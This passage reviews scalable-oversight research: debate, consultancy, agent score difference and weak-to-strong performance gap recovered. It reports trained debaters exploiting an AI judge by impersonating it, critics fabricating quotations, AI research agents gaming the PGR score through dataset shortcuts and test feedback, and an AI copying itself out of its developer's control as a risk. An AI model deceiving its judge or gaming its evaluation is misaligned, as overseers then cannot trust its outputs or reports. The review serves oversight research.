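The same choice affects the finding that persuasive consultants make judges less accurate. Here are invented figures for a judge and two consultants, one more persuasive than the other:

| | Less persuasive consultant | More persuasive consultant |
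|---|---|---|
| Judge agrees when the consultant is right | 80% | 95% |
| Judge agrees when the consultant is wrong | 50% | 80% |
| Accuracy if the consultant is right half the time | 65% | 57.5% |
| Accuracy if the consultant is right 90% of the time | 77% | 87.5% |

Greater persuasiveness lowers accuracy in one design and raises it in the other, but in both the judge becomes much worse at resisting a wrong consultant. For someone worried about deception, the second row of the table is therefore more useful than either accuracy figure. Likewise, the 40% success rate of dishonest human consultants is a better measure of the danger than the overall score of 74%.

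Open consultancy is also hard to improve on. Recchia and colleagues observe that neither their own work nor Kenton's 2024 study did so reliably. But these experiments probably used a weak version. Fabien Roger, who coined the term in 2024, meant a consultant trained to make the judge believe its chosen answer, and argued that the baseline is strong only with this training. A consultant that has learned what convinces a particular judge could be right less often than an untrained one and still persuade the judge as often.

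### A critic that is free to agree

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky et al., May 2026) reports an experiment that avoided both confounds. The judge could see the whole problem and the proposed answer, and no model had to defend an answer it thought wrong. A *proposer* wrote a solution and argued for it, and a *critic*, another instance of the same model, decided whether to agree. The judge then ruled the solution right or wrong. The baseline was open consultancy, which had no critic.

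The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and 120 abstract puzzles, in which the solver has to infer a rule from examples and apply it to a grid. A computer could check every answer. The researchers tested five pairings of a stronger debater with a weaker judge:

| Task | Debaters | Judge | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Change in macro-F1 from debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
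| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 points |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 points |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 points |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 points |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 points |

The three large gains are statistically significant and the other two changes are not. The gain for the larger Qwen pairing fell to 7.3 points when the researchers gave the judge a simpler prompt, mainly because consultancy improved. They treat the lower figure as more reliable.

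In the three successful pairings, adding a critic cut the false positive rate by 7.3 to 10 percentage points, while the judges rejected correct answers about as often as before. In the puzzles, a proposer's explanation helped the judge recognise a correct solution but also made a wrong one look better. The critic countered this by giving the judge something specific to check, such as an example that the proposed rule didn't fit.

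Debate failed for the other two pairings because their critics were little or no better than their judges at checking answers. The gpt-oss critic was very slightly worse than its judge, and the smaller Qwen critic was better by only 0.7 points of macro-F1. The failure wasn't due to debaters being no better at checking answers than at producing them, since every debater in the study was better at checking. Alone, the models solved between 60% and 74% of the problems, and as checkers they were right 76% to 91% of the time.

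The judges in these two pairings also behaved differently. The researchers reviewed transcripts to see how often a judge worked through the problem itself before reaching a correct verdict. The gpt-oss judge did so in 67% to 82% of the reviewed consultancies but in only 16% to 31% of the debates. Once a critic had spoken, the judge tended to summarise the two sides' arguments instead of checking who was right. The judges in the successful pairings worked through the problem themselves in at least 78% of cases under every format.

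Rebuttals made no measurable difference. In the successful pairings, judges gave the same verdict on 94% to 99% of problems whether they saw the full debate or only the solution and the critic's opening statement. A developer who wants one verdict per answer could therefore save money by asking for a single critique. Elasky and colleagues don't extend this conclusion to training, where further rounds may affect what the debaters learn.

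Like the teams in the previous section, these judges should be compared with the model working alone. With a critic present, the successful judges came within three points of the critic's own macro-F1, so using the critic's verdicts as labels would have worked about as well. The judge is useful only if it can resist a critic that is wrong or dishonest. These critics were free to give their own verdicts, and most of their mistakes were approvals of bad answers rather than invented objections. The experiment is therefore good evidence that an honest critic helps a weaker judge, but it provides only weak evidence about debate between models that try to mislead the judge.

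Elasky and colleagues are cautious about their explanation, which rests on only five pairings. The critic's advantage and the judge's willingness to check were both present in three pairings and both absent in two, so neither was tested without the other. The puzzles were also much harder for the judges than the code, so it is difficult to separate the critic's advantage from a general difference in ability. Every judge came from the same developer as its debaters, and such models may share blind spots, in which case a critic from another developer might do better.

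### Human judges in 2026

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reports an experiment with human judges that probably favours debate less than it appears to. The researchers recruited 507 people online and tested them on claims about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as mirror life. About half the participants started with a false general belief about the topic. Each participant answered a two-option question, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioned a single consultant, and then answered again. The researchers assigned the debaters and consultants the answers they argued for.

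Debate raised judge accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain, while consultancy left it almost unchanged, at 51.3% before and 48.8% after. But the debate group started below the 50% expected from random guessing, and the consultancy group started just above it. If the debate group had simply discarded their first answers and guessed at random, their accuracy would have risen by nearly nine points on average. The two groups' final scores differed by about nine points, which is less than the sixteen-point gain that debate appeared to produce.

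It also isn't clear that 57.6% is better than guessing. In a companion experiment, Carro and colleagues asked people after the debate about a different claim on the same topic, to see whether the correction would carry over. Accuracy was 58.4%, which they could not statistically distinguish from chance. They take the similarity of the two scores as a sign that the benefit of debate transfers to related questions, but one could equally say that both are too close to 50% to support much of a conclusion.

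Pooling people's answers helped more. The accuracy of majority verdicts rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it, and weighting votes by confidence brought it to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate with each other did not improve accuracy. Confident answers were more often right. Among participants who read debates, 61.3% of all final answers were correct, compared with 74% of those given with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100. In Michael's 2023 experiment, judges who were at least 95% confident after a human debate were right 88% of the time.

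The results for AI judges were mostly null or negative. Of the eight models that judged debates without any instructions about what to believe, only GPT-5.2 improved significantly. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o barely changed, and all three small open models became less accurate. Gemma 3 4B fell the most, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Consultancy could also reduce accuracy, as it did for Claude Sonnet 4, which fell from 84.4% to 76.6%.

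The paper's title contrasts humans with models, but the two groups had very different starting accuracy. The five commercial models answered between 85% and 93% of the questions correctly before any debate, so their accuracy had little room to rise and much more room to fall. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers also instructed models to hold a true or a false belief about each topic, which lowered their starting accuracy to about 50%. Debate then significantly improved the accuracy of two of the five, GPT-4o by 7 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro by nearly 10. Claude Sonnet 4 still didn't improve, and became less accurate when it had been given a false belief. However, a model that keeps its assigned false belief after the debate may just be following its instructions.

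Together with Recchia's experiments, these results make the case for debate with human judges fairly weak. Carro and colleagues used a recent model but assigned the consultant an answer to defend, so their work doesn't provide the comparison with open consultancy that Recchia and colleagues found missing.

### What training does to the judge's accuracy

Almost all of these experiments tested a judge against debaters that had not learned how to win over that judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained debaters to do so, using reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model tries many responses and training favours those that an AI judge rewards. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to monitor the experiment.

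In the baseline, the judge saw only the model's solution. Rewards kept rising during training, but the share of correct solutions fell after an early peak, and so did the judge's MCC. The model had learned to exploit the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained text in which it impersonated the judge or a critic. It also declared problems flawed and adopted an authoritative tone. The judge's written evaluations shrank from around 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

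The judge's MCC stayed high for much longer when a critic was added. The same model played both roles, and the critic's reward increased as the solution's reward decreased. The share of correct solutions peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% in the baseline, and stayed near its peak. The researchers consider this stability more important than the two-point gain because, without ground truth, a developer could not tell when accuracy had peaked and training should stop.

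The protection depended on restricting the critic. In early runs without a word limit, critics wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this, though they also prevented critics from explaining subtle errors properly. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues think debate training will by default teach the players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

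They also found that rebuttals helped when they weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting it to fewer than fifty words. The critic then began bluffing and made up quotations from the solution, and letting the proposer reply made the judge's verdicts more reliable. Replies didn't help with the ordinary judge, which matches what Elasky and colleagues found without training. This suggests that a rebuttal is worth adding when the critic lies and the judge can't catch it unaided.

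Arcadia Alignment (2026) found mixed results on the same point in an experiment that imitated training instead of running it. The group had a model write many solutions and critiques, then selected those that the judge scored most favourably for their side. It measured how often the selected solution was right, which differs from judge accuracy but is closer to what a developer wants from training. On programming problems, stronger selection without a critic produced solutions that won more often but were right less often. Adding a critic reversed the fall in correctness. A rebuttal round helped further on programming and grid puzzles, but reduced correctness on formal mathematical proofs.

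In Arcadia's experiment, selecting the most damaging critique instead of taking an ordinary one made no measurable difference, and nearly all the benefit came from having a critic at all. This fits poorly with the theory of debate, in which the pressure on both sides to win is supposed to bring out the truth. But the main tests covered only 28 questions, and Arcadia notes that a strong critic may matter only once the proposer has learned to beat a weak one. In the DeepMind experiments, where training went much further, preliminary runs with a critic that did not learn did no better than runs with no critic.

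## Agent score difference as a measure of the reward for honesty

Training changes a model according to the rewards it earns, so a developer needs to know whether honesty earns more than lying. Judge accuracy doesn't measure this. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues illustrate the problem with the trusting judge from the first section, who believes every answer and is accurate only because the model is usually right. That judge would reward a wrong answer just as much, so the protocol wouldn't stop training from making the model less honest.

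They propose measuring the difference in reward directly. *Agent score difference* (ASD) is the score a model earns by arguing for the true answer minus the score it earns by arguing for the false one:

ASD = log *p*(true) − log *p*(false).

The experimenter runs the protocol twice on each question, once with the model arguing for the true answer and once with it arguing for the false answer. After each run, the judge gives a probability to the answer the model argued for, called *p*(true) in the first case and *p*(false) in the second.

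Within a single run, the judge's probabilities for the two answers add up to one. But *p*(true) and *p*(false) come from different runs, so they can both be high. For example, Akbir Khan says he can write a plausible argument that the square root of 3 is rational and another that it is irrational. A judge who hears only one of these arguments may accept it, whichever it is, but has to choose after hearing both.

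Khan was replying to Fabien Roger's *Open consultancy* (2024), which had already argued that if a consultant can choose its side, training it to be convincing will push it towards the truth whenever the truth is easier to argue for, that is, whenever ASD is positive. Khan saw no reason to expect this in consultancy, where a non-expert judge hears nothing to compare the argument with.

### Three judges

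Here are three invented judges. The accuracy columns use each probability as the rate at which the judge accepts the answer, and the logarithms are natural.

| Judge | *p*(true) | *p*(false) | ASD | Accuracy if the model is honest 90% of the time | Accuracy if the model always lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts the model completely | 1 | 1 | 0 | 90% | 0% |
| Is swayed by one-sided argument | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.29 | 76% | 40% |
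| Ignores the model | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.85 | 70% | 70% |

With a mostly honest model, accuracy ranks the judges in exactly the opposite order to ASD.

ASD can be read as the bonus it would take to make a model lie, if the model maximizes only its total score. Under the trusting judge, any bonus is enough. Training does not favor the truth, so the model may drift towards lies if they are even slightly easier to produce. Under the judge who is swayed by argument, honesty earns a higher score, but a bonus of 0.3 for lying would outweigh the difference.

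The judge who ignores the model offers the largest reward for honesty, but only because this judge already leans towards the right answer. On a question where the judge gives the right answer a probability of 0.3 and the wrong answer 0.7, ASD is −0.85 and training teaches the model to repeat the judge's mistake. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues compare this arrangement to supervised learning, in which a model learns to reproduce labels. A judge who ignores the model is a sensible baseline, since a protocol with a lower ASD rewards honesty less than ignoring the model would.

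### When ASD and judge accuracy coincide

In simultaneous debate, both debaters write their arguments before seeing the other's. If they are copies of the same model, the judge reads the same transcript whichever debater the experimenter is scoring. *p*(false) is then 1 − *p*(true), and

ASD = log [*p*(true) / (1 − *p*(true))].

In simultaneous debate, ASD rises whenever the judge's belief in the true answer rises, so it is another way of expressing how well the judge did. The same formula applies to a judge who ignores the model, so switching to ASD makes little difference to whether simultaneous debate beats an unaided judge. The switch matters for protocols in which the judge hears only one side, such as consultancy. Judge accuracy in consultancy depends on how often the consultant argues for the right answer, as the previous section showed, but ASD doesn't.

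It does depend on how the experimenter turns beliefs into scores. A logarithm becomes infinite if the judge gives an answer zero probability, so in practice Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues use the Brier score, which is based on squared errors. Their Brier formula for ASD simplifies to

2 × (*p*(true) − *p*(false)),

which runs from −2 to 2 and gives 0, 0.4 and 0.8 for the three judges above. The two versions can disagree about which protocol is better. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 give 0.41 with logarithms and 0.6 with Brier scores, while probabilities of 0.3 and 0.15 give 0.69 and 0.3. The right choice is whichever matches the reward that the developer will actually use in training.

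### Expected agent score

ASD describes the reward for honesty with the models that exist now. To estimate how it will change as models improve, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues define *expected agent score* (EAS), the score a model would earn on average if its choice of side responded to the incentives:

EAS = *q* × log *p*(true) + (1 − *q*) × log *p*(false),

where *q* is the probability that the model argues for the truth:

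*q* = e^(ASD/β) / (1 + e^(ASD/β)).

The number β sets how closely the model follows the reward. When β is close to zero, the model always argues for the side with the higher reward, and when β is very large, it picks a side at random. When β = 1 and the judge is the one swayed by argument, the model argues for the truth 57% of the time. Its EAS is then 0.57 × (−0.22) + 0.43 × (−0.51), or about −0.35. With the trusting judge, EAS is zero, the highest value possible. A high EAS can therefore mean that the model is persuasive or that the judge is gullible.

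The researchers plot each model's ASD against its EAS and fit a line. If the line slopes upwards, models that are better at persuading the judge also gain more from being honest, which suggests that the protocol will keep rewarding honesty as models become more capable. Earlier studies did something similar with Elo ratings calculated from debates between models, but a consultant has no opponent, so it can't be given such a rating.

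The new method calculates EAS and ASD from the same two probabilities, which weakens its evidence. In simultaneous debate with β = 1, both depend only on *p*(true). If *p*(true) rises from 0.6 to 0.8, ASD rises from 0.41 to 1.39 and EAS from −0.67 to −0.50. On questions where the judge favours the true answer, the two always rise together, whatever caused the change. Averages also include questions where the judge favours the false answer, so an upward slope isn't guaranteed. But an upward slope is weaker evidence than a link between judge accuracy and an independent measure of persuasiveness.

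### The demonstration experiment

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried the measure on 100 school mathematics problems, each paired with a false answer that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had designed to look plausible. GPT-4o mini was the only judge. The models that argued were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, each with and without a calculator, and DeepSeek-V3 without one.

The experiments covered an unaided judge, debate, consultancy and a protocol called Propaganda, in which the judge reads a single one-sided argument and can't ask questions. Propaganda is meant as a simplified version of training on human approval. Debate and consultancy each had four versions, which differed in the number of turns and in one other feature: whether the debaters wrote simultaneously in debate, and who spoke first in consultancy.

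| Protocol | Average ASD (Brier) | Implied gap between *p*(true) and *p*(false) | Slope of ASD against EAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 1.37 to 1.42 | 68 to 71 points | 0.67 to 1.96 |
| Unaided judge | 1.24 | 62 points | none |
| Propaganda | 1.23 | 61 points | 12.06 |
| Consultancy | 0.28 to 0.37 | 14 to 18 points | −7.16 to 6.82 |

Debate scored highest, but its lead over the unaided judge is modest. When the scores are converted back into probabilities, the judge gave the right answer an average probability of 81% without help and about 85% after simultaneous debate. The table of results has no margins of error. Neither the number of turns nor the order of speaking made a significant difference in debate, though the researchers suspect the problems were too simple for longer debates to help.

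An earlier study built on the same code repository, *Inference-only debate experiments using math problems*, also used 100 questions from this set, but with four judges and seven debaters, and its results were less favourable to debate. Debate did not consistently beat the unaided judge, and more persuasive debaters did not make judges more accurate. The new measure can't explain much of the disagreement between the studies, because it is nearly the same as the old one for debate. The choice of judge may explain more, since the earlier study found signs that judges favour debaters similar to themselves. An experiment with only one judge can't show how much its ranking depends on that judge.

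Consultancy scored so low that its ranking is probably not due to chance. Propaganda also presents only one side but scored far higher, so the researchers conclude that letting the judge converse with the model makes the judge easier to manipulate. But some of the difference may come from the instructions given to the models. Consultants were told that their sole goal was to convince the judge and that it didn't matter whether their arguments were correct. Propaganda models received the instructions written for debaters, which were to expect an opponent and to look for a plausible reading of the question that would make their answer right.

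The slopes, each based on five model configurations, are even less informative. For consultancy, they are negative when the judge starts the conversation and positive when the consultant does, and the researchers found no significant trend. Propaganda has by far the steepest slope. Taken literally, this would mean that as models become more capable, simple training on approval becomes safer much faster than debate does, the opposite of the worry that motivates scalable oversight.

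An average can also hide questions on which lying scores higher than honesty. If ASD is 0.9 on 95 questions and −0.6 on the other five, the average is 0.83, but a model that can recognise the five will score higher by lying on them. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest that future work look at the worst cases instead, because a single piece of vulnerable code that the judge misses could be enough for an AI to copy itself out of its developer's control.

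### Lying on request and lying by choice

All these figures come from models that argued for a false answer because the experimenter told them to. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge that their results hold only if current models can simulate dishonesty reasonably well. As mentioned in the first section, Recchia and colleagues also worry that models trained to be honest may be bad at lying. Suppose such a model convinces the judge of the false answer with probability 0.3, while a model determined to deceive would do so with probability 0.6. If *p*(true) is 0.8, the measured ASD is 0.98, but the true figure is 0.29.

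A deceptive model would also choose its own lie. In the demonstration experiment, each question came with one false answer. Suppose a question has three, which the judge would believe with probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.7. An experimenter who happened to assign the first would again report an ASD of 0.98, but a model that chose the most convincing lie would face an ASD of only 0.13. The experiment could instead understate the reward for honesty, because a model told to deceive can devote all its effort to the argument, while one that deceives without being told to may also have to hide its motive.

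Roger suggested a more direct test in a discussion of the 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues. Researchers would train a consultant to be as convincing as possible, let it choose its side, and see whether it learns to defend answers that it believes are wrong. In a harder version, they would add a small reward for bad answers to find out whether training strongly favours honesty or the consultant merely happened to stay honest. Based on ASD, the consultant should stay honest while the added reward is smaller than ASD and start lying once it is larger. If it started lying at a much smaller reward, that would suggest that the prompted lies had been too weak.

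Another approach would be to compare lies that models tell on request with lies they tell without being asked. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) provides much of the method for this. It tested 18 models in conversations with a simulated customer and recorded whether the model lied, whether the customer noticed and whether the model withheld something it owed. A false claim counted only if the supporting quotation matched a line in the transcript. Researchers could repeat such conversations with an explicit instruction to lie and compare how often the customer noticed. There doesn't seem to be a published comparison of this kind.

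### ASD and later work

Few researchers appear to have adopted ASD. Recchia and colleagues mention it but score their own experiments by accuracy, and Elasky and colleagues use macro-F1.

Elasky's team arrived at a measure close to ASD in a different way. In the discussion of *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), Julian Michael raised the bias in macro-F1 that the previous section described. The team then recalculated its results with *Youden's J*, which is the share of right answers that the judge approves minus the share of wrong answers that it approves. For a judge who only says yes or no, this is *p*(true) − *p*(false), or half of the Brier version of ASD. A judge who approves everything scores zero on both.

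The improvement from debate remained statistically significant in all five combinations of pairing and task where the team had reported one. For the larger Qwen pairing on programming problems, debate raised plain accuracy by 7.6 points, but it raised the average of the success rates on right and wrong answers by 14.3 points, which equals a rise of almost 29 points in *J*. The gains differ because most of the proposed programs were correct, so plain accuracy gave little weight to catching the faulty ones.

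However, the wrong answers in that experiment were honest mistakes, whereas ASD compares a true and a false argument about the same question. Michael's other objection was that the debaters weren't trying to beat each other, and he thinks scalable oversight research needs to test the adversarial case. *J* could be high when measured on honest mistakes even if the judge would fall for a deliberate lie.

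Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues warn that no benchmark can replace a mathematical guarantee, and some later work has looked for one. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2026), in *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets*, propose a market for information as an oversight method, though they call their current mechanism imperfect and want tighter guarantees. *Honest Reporting in Scored Oversight* (2026) proves that, under one class of scoring rules, honest reports earn the highest expected score, and calculates how much a false report lowers that score. The proof covers only agents that maximise their score. ASD has the same limitation, because a model with other incentives may lie even if doing so lowers its score.

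## Performance gap recovered

*Performance gap recovered* (PGR) scores the trained model, whereas the measures described so far score a judge's verdicts or the resulting rewards. Researchers use it in experiments where a strong model learns from a weak model's labels. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI introduced it in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* to measure how much of a strong model's ability its developers can still use when its supervisor makes mistakes.

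### Three training runs and a formula

The experiment takes three runs of *fine-tuning*, which is further training of an existing model on examples of one task.

1. The weak model, or *teacher*, learns from correct labels. It then labels a fresh set of examples, making some mistakes.
2. The strong model, or *student*, learns from the teacher's labels.
3. Another copy of the strong model learns from correct labels. Its score is the *strong ceiling*, which stands for the best that the strong model can do.

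The experimenters test all three on the same questions and calculate

PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak),

where "weak" is the teacher's score and "weak-to-strong" is the student's. If the teacher scores 60%, the student 72% and the ceiling model 80%, PGR is 12/20, or 0.6. A student that copies every label its teacher would give, mistakes included, gets 0, and one that matches the ceiling gets 1. The formula has the same form as the share of the gap to experts closed in sandwiching experiments, with the teacher in place of the unaided person and the ceiling in place of the experts.

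A student with a PGR of 1 can still be unreliable. In this example, it would be wrong on one question in five. A student with a higher PGR can also be less accurate than one with a lower PGR. Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an old image classifier that was right on 56.6% of images, to teach two stronger vision models. One reached 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7%, for a PGR of 0.58. The other was more accurate, at 64.2%, but its ceiling was 74.9%, so its PGR was only 0.42.

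A better teacher can also raise the student's accuracy without raising PGR. Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on science questions labelled by either of two smaller models. With the better teacher, the student's accuracy was 88.1% instead of 77.9%, but PGR was 0.45 instead of 0.46.

The formula also ignores how well the strong model does before anyone supervises it. Suppose the strong model in the first example already scores 75% when prompted without fine-tuning. Learning from the teacher has then lowered its accuracy to 72%, but PGR is still 0.6. Something like this happened in the chess experiments by Burns and colleagues, where some students with very weak teachers did worse than the same model without any fine-tuning. Experiments that report PGR therefore need a comparison with the strong model before fine-tuning,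 just as experiments on assisted accuracy needed one with the model working alone.

### Small gaps and values outside the range

Because PGR is a ratio, it becomes unstable when the teacher is nearly as good as the ceiling. If the teacher scores 78%, the student 79% and the ceiling 80%, PGR is 0.5, but one point of noise in the student's score would move it to 0 or 1. If the ceiling were measured at 79% instead, PGR would be 1, and at 81% it would be 0.33. One point is a small amount of noise, since a score of 80% on a test of 1,600 questions has a standard error of one point, and repeating the training with a different random seed adds further variation.

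PGR is negative when the student does worse than its teacher. In experiments by Lang and colleagues, one training method gave a PGR of 0.61 on science questions and −0.11 on yes-or-no questions about a passage, using the same two models for both. On the second task, the teacher scored 64.9% and the student 62.2%, against a ceiling of 89.9%. The gap between teacher and ceiling was 25 points, so the negative PGR reflects a real drop of nearly three points rather than a small denominator.

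PGR exceeds 1 when the student beats the ceiling. This is possible because the ceiling comes from another training run, which may not bring out everything the model can do. In some cases, the teacher's labels may even be easier to learn from, since they are usually probabilities and can express doubt. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict which of two responses is preferable. On one safety dataset, a Llama student scored 90.8%, compared with 85.9% for its teacher and a ceiling of 89.3%, so PGR was 1.46.

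On the same dataset, a Qwen student in their experiments had a PGR of more than 10. The teacher scored 87.97%, the ceiling 88.05% and the student 88.79%, so the student's gain over the teacher was divided by a gap of only 0.08 points. Across three training runs, the teacher's and the ceiling's scores each had a standard deviation of over 0.4 points, about five times that gap. A PGR of 10 here means only that the student was slightly better than its teacher.

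If the ceiling is below the teacher's accuracy, the denominator is negative and a less accurate student gets a higher PGR. On one dataset that differed from the training data, Le and colleagues report accuracies of 59.4% for a teacher, 58.4% for the strong model trained on correct labels and 56.8% for a student. The formula would give this student a PGR of about 2.5, although it was the least accurate of the three. Le and colleagues also report plain differences in accuracy, which don't have this problem.

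### The original results

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family that OpenAI had trained only to predict text. Training the largest took about ten million times as much computation as training the smallest. The tasks were 22 sets of language questions converted to a yes-or-no format, chess puzzles in which the model had to find the best move, and reward modelling. A *reward model* predicts which of two responses people will prefer, and developers use its predictions as rewards when they train a chatbot. The data for this task had been used to train ChatGPT's reward models.

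| Task | PGR with plain fine-tuning | Effect of a larger student |
|---|---|---|
| Language questions | Above 0.2 even with very weak teachers, often above 0.5 for the largest students | PGR rose |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the weakest teachers, above 0.4 in some cases where the gap was small | PGR fell |
| Reward modelling | About 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | Little change |

Students almost always outperformed their teachers, even though the training rewarded them for reproducing the teacher's labels. But PGR was lowest on reward modelling, the task closest to how developers train chatbots. Burns and colleagues concluded that training on human ratings would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

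Of the methods tested for raising PGR on the language questions, the most successful was the *confidence loss*, which trains the student partly on its own predictions. In the strongest version, the training target is 25% the teacher's label and 75% the student's own prediction, rounded to yes or no. If the teacher gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and the student's prediction rounds to "yes", the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or about 0.83. The student can then keep a confident answer that contradicts its teacher's. With the weakest teacher and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. It helped less or did harm when the two models were closer in ability.

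Replacing one large step with three smaller ones helped on chess. The weak model supervised a slightly larger model, which supervised a larger one, which supervised the largest. The same procedure helped only slightly on language questions and not at all on reward modelling, and no other method worked on every task either.

### Which mistakes a student copies

PGR depends on the kind of mistakes the teacher makes as well as how many. Burns and colleagues created several sets of labels with the same accuracy but different patterns of error. When the errors were random, the student could not learn to predict them and ended up far more accurate than its labels. When a simple rule could reproduce the errors, the student learned the rule and improved little on its teacher.

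In the most extreme test, every question included an added sentence stating what the teacher thought the answer was, so the student only had to repeat the teacher's opinion. The teacher's accuracy and the student's knowledge were unchanged, but average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 with plain fine-tuning, and from around 0.8 to 0.05 with the confidence loss.

It is risky to assume that a PGR measured with model teachers will hold for human teachers. In the main experiments, larger students copied their teachers' mistakes less often than smaller students did, perhaps because a small model's mistakes are hard for another model to predict. Human mistakes may be easier to predict for a model trained on a great deal of human writing. Burns and colleagues acknowledge this difference.

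PGR also depends on the amount of training. With unlimited examples, a student trained only to match its teacher should learn to imitate it perfectly, giving a PGR of 0. When the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data. On the language questions, stopping at the best point instead of at the end raised PGR by 0.15, but identifying that point requires correct labels. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues had the same problem when they trained models against an AI judge.

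### AI agents that searched for a higher PGR

Performance gap recovered is a single number that a computer can calculate, which makes it an attractive target for automated research. In April 2026, Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues that used AI agents to look for better ways to train a strong model on a weak model's labels. The weak teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, and the strong student was Qwen3-4B-Base, which has about eight times as many parameters.

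The study used three tasks, each with two possible answers. In the chat task, the model predicted which of two responses people preferred. In the other two, it judged whether a maths solution or a piece of code was correct. Each task had one test set that resembled the training data and another that differed from it. The second test set for code, for example, contained harder problems.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work. Their best PGR on the chat task was 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same task for five days, or 800 hours in total, at a cost of about $18,000. Each agent began with a different broad suggestion, such as reweighting the training examples. The agents proposed methods, ran experiments and shared their findings. They did not have the correct labels, but they could submit predictions to a server as often as they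 liked and get a PGR for each submission. Their best method reached a PGR of 0.97.

The human figure is a baseline for existing methods, not a measure of what two researchers could invent. Even so, a rise from 0.23 to 0.97 is far too large to come from tuning alone, and several of the methods have a sensible rationale. One, with a PGR of 0.78, prompts the untrained student to choose between two responses, using several wordings and both orders. It uses the pattern of agreement and disagreement to estimate when the teacher is likely to be wrong, then combines this estimate with the student's choice to produce new labels. The student trains on these labels, and the procedure repeats with the improved student.

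Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), reports results for two of the methods on tasks the agents had not developed them for. The best method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code. The second-best scored 0.75 on maths but worsened performance on code. Wen and colleagues say this method relied heavily on the student's initial guesses, which were much weaker on code. They allowed themselves to retune each method's settings for the new task but not to change the method.

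The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the score on held-out data by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic calls the method the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues report that it had a PGR of 0.78, so the method with a PGR of 0.97 remains untested at that scale. The researchers attribute the failure to the model's initial preferences, which were too weak to correct the labels, and suspect that a better way of asking for those preferences might have helped.

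### What heavy optimisation did to the metric

The agents got some of their high scores without learning from a weak teacher. They found regularities in the maths and coding datasets that happened to predict the right answer, and they used feedback from the scoring system to improve their answers to the test questions. Some solutions used neither the teacher's labels nor the student's knowledge. PGR doesn't distinguish such solutions from real ones, because its formula includes only three scores and nothing about how the student reached its score.

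Anthropic says the researchers detected and disqualified these entries. But Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of them, despite considerable effort to make the datasets hard to exploit. After the researchers patched the old ways to game the score, the agents found new ones. The second test sets did not reliably expose the problem, since regularities in the maths and coding data often held there too. Limiting submissions worked only when the agents got very few, around ten over hundreds of hours of research. With a looser limit, the agents used their submissions more carefully. The researchers chose the chat task for the main search because it was harder to exploit.

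Repeated scoring can inflate PGR even if nobody exploits anything. Suppose 100 methods are equally good, the gap between teacher and ceiling is ten points, and each measured score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of one point. The highest of the 100 scores will be about 2.5 points too high on average, which inflates that method's PGR by about 0.25, slightly more than the human baseline's entire PGR. This is only an illustration, because real submissions are not independent. Wen and colleagues do acknowledge that unlimited submissions in effect turned their test set into a set for choosing between methods.

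Their remedy is to use entirely new datasets to test any method that agents discover. They also suggest giving agents several domains and datasets during the search, so that a trick that works on only one scores lower. By this standard, the 0.94 on maths and the 0.47 on code are better evidence than the 0.97, though retuning may have slightly inflated them too. The benefit was too small to detect in the production trial, which used a new model as well as new data.

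### Unfamiliar data

A supervisor's labels may also be wrong because the material is unfamiliar. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, give the example of a radiologist who misreads scans from a different machine. They trained a teacher on ordinary photographs, then trained a student on the teacher's labels for photographs corrupted in one of 19 ways. For 11 of the 19 corruptions, the student was less accurate than its teacher on images corrupted the same way, so PGR was negative.

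Results improved when the student had several teachers and learned how much to trust each one. In most cases, the student came to give the most weight to the most accurate teacher, even though it never saw the correct labels. This helps only if some of the teachers perform better on the new material than others.

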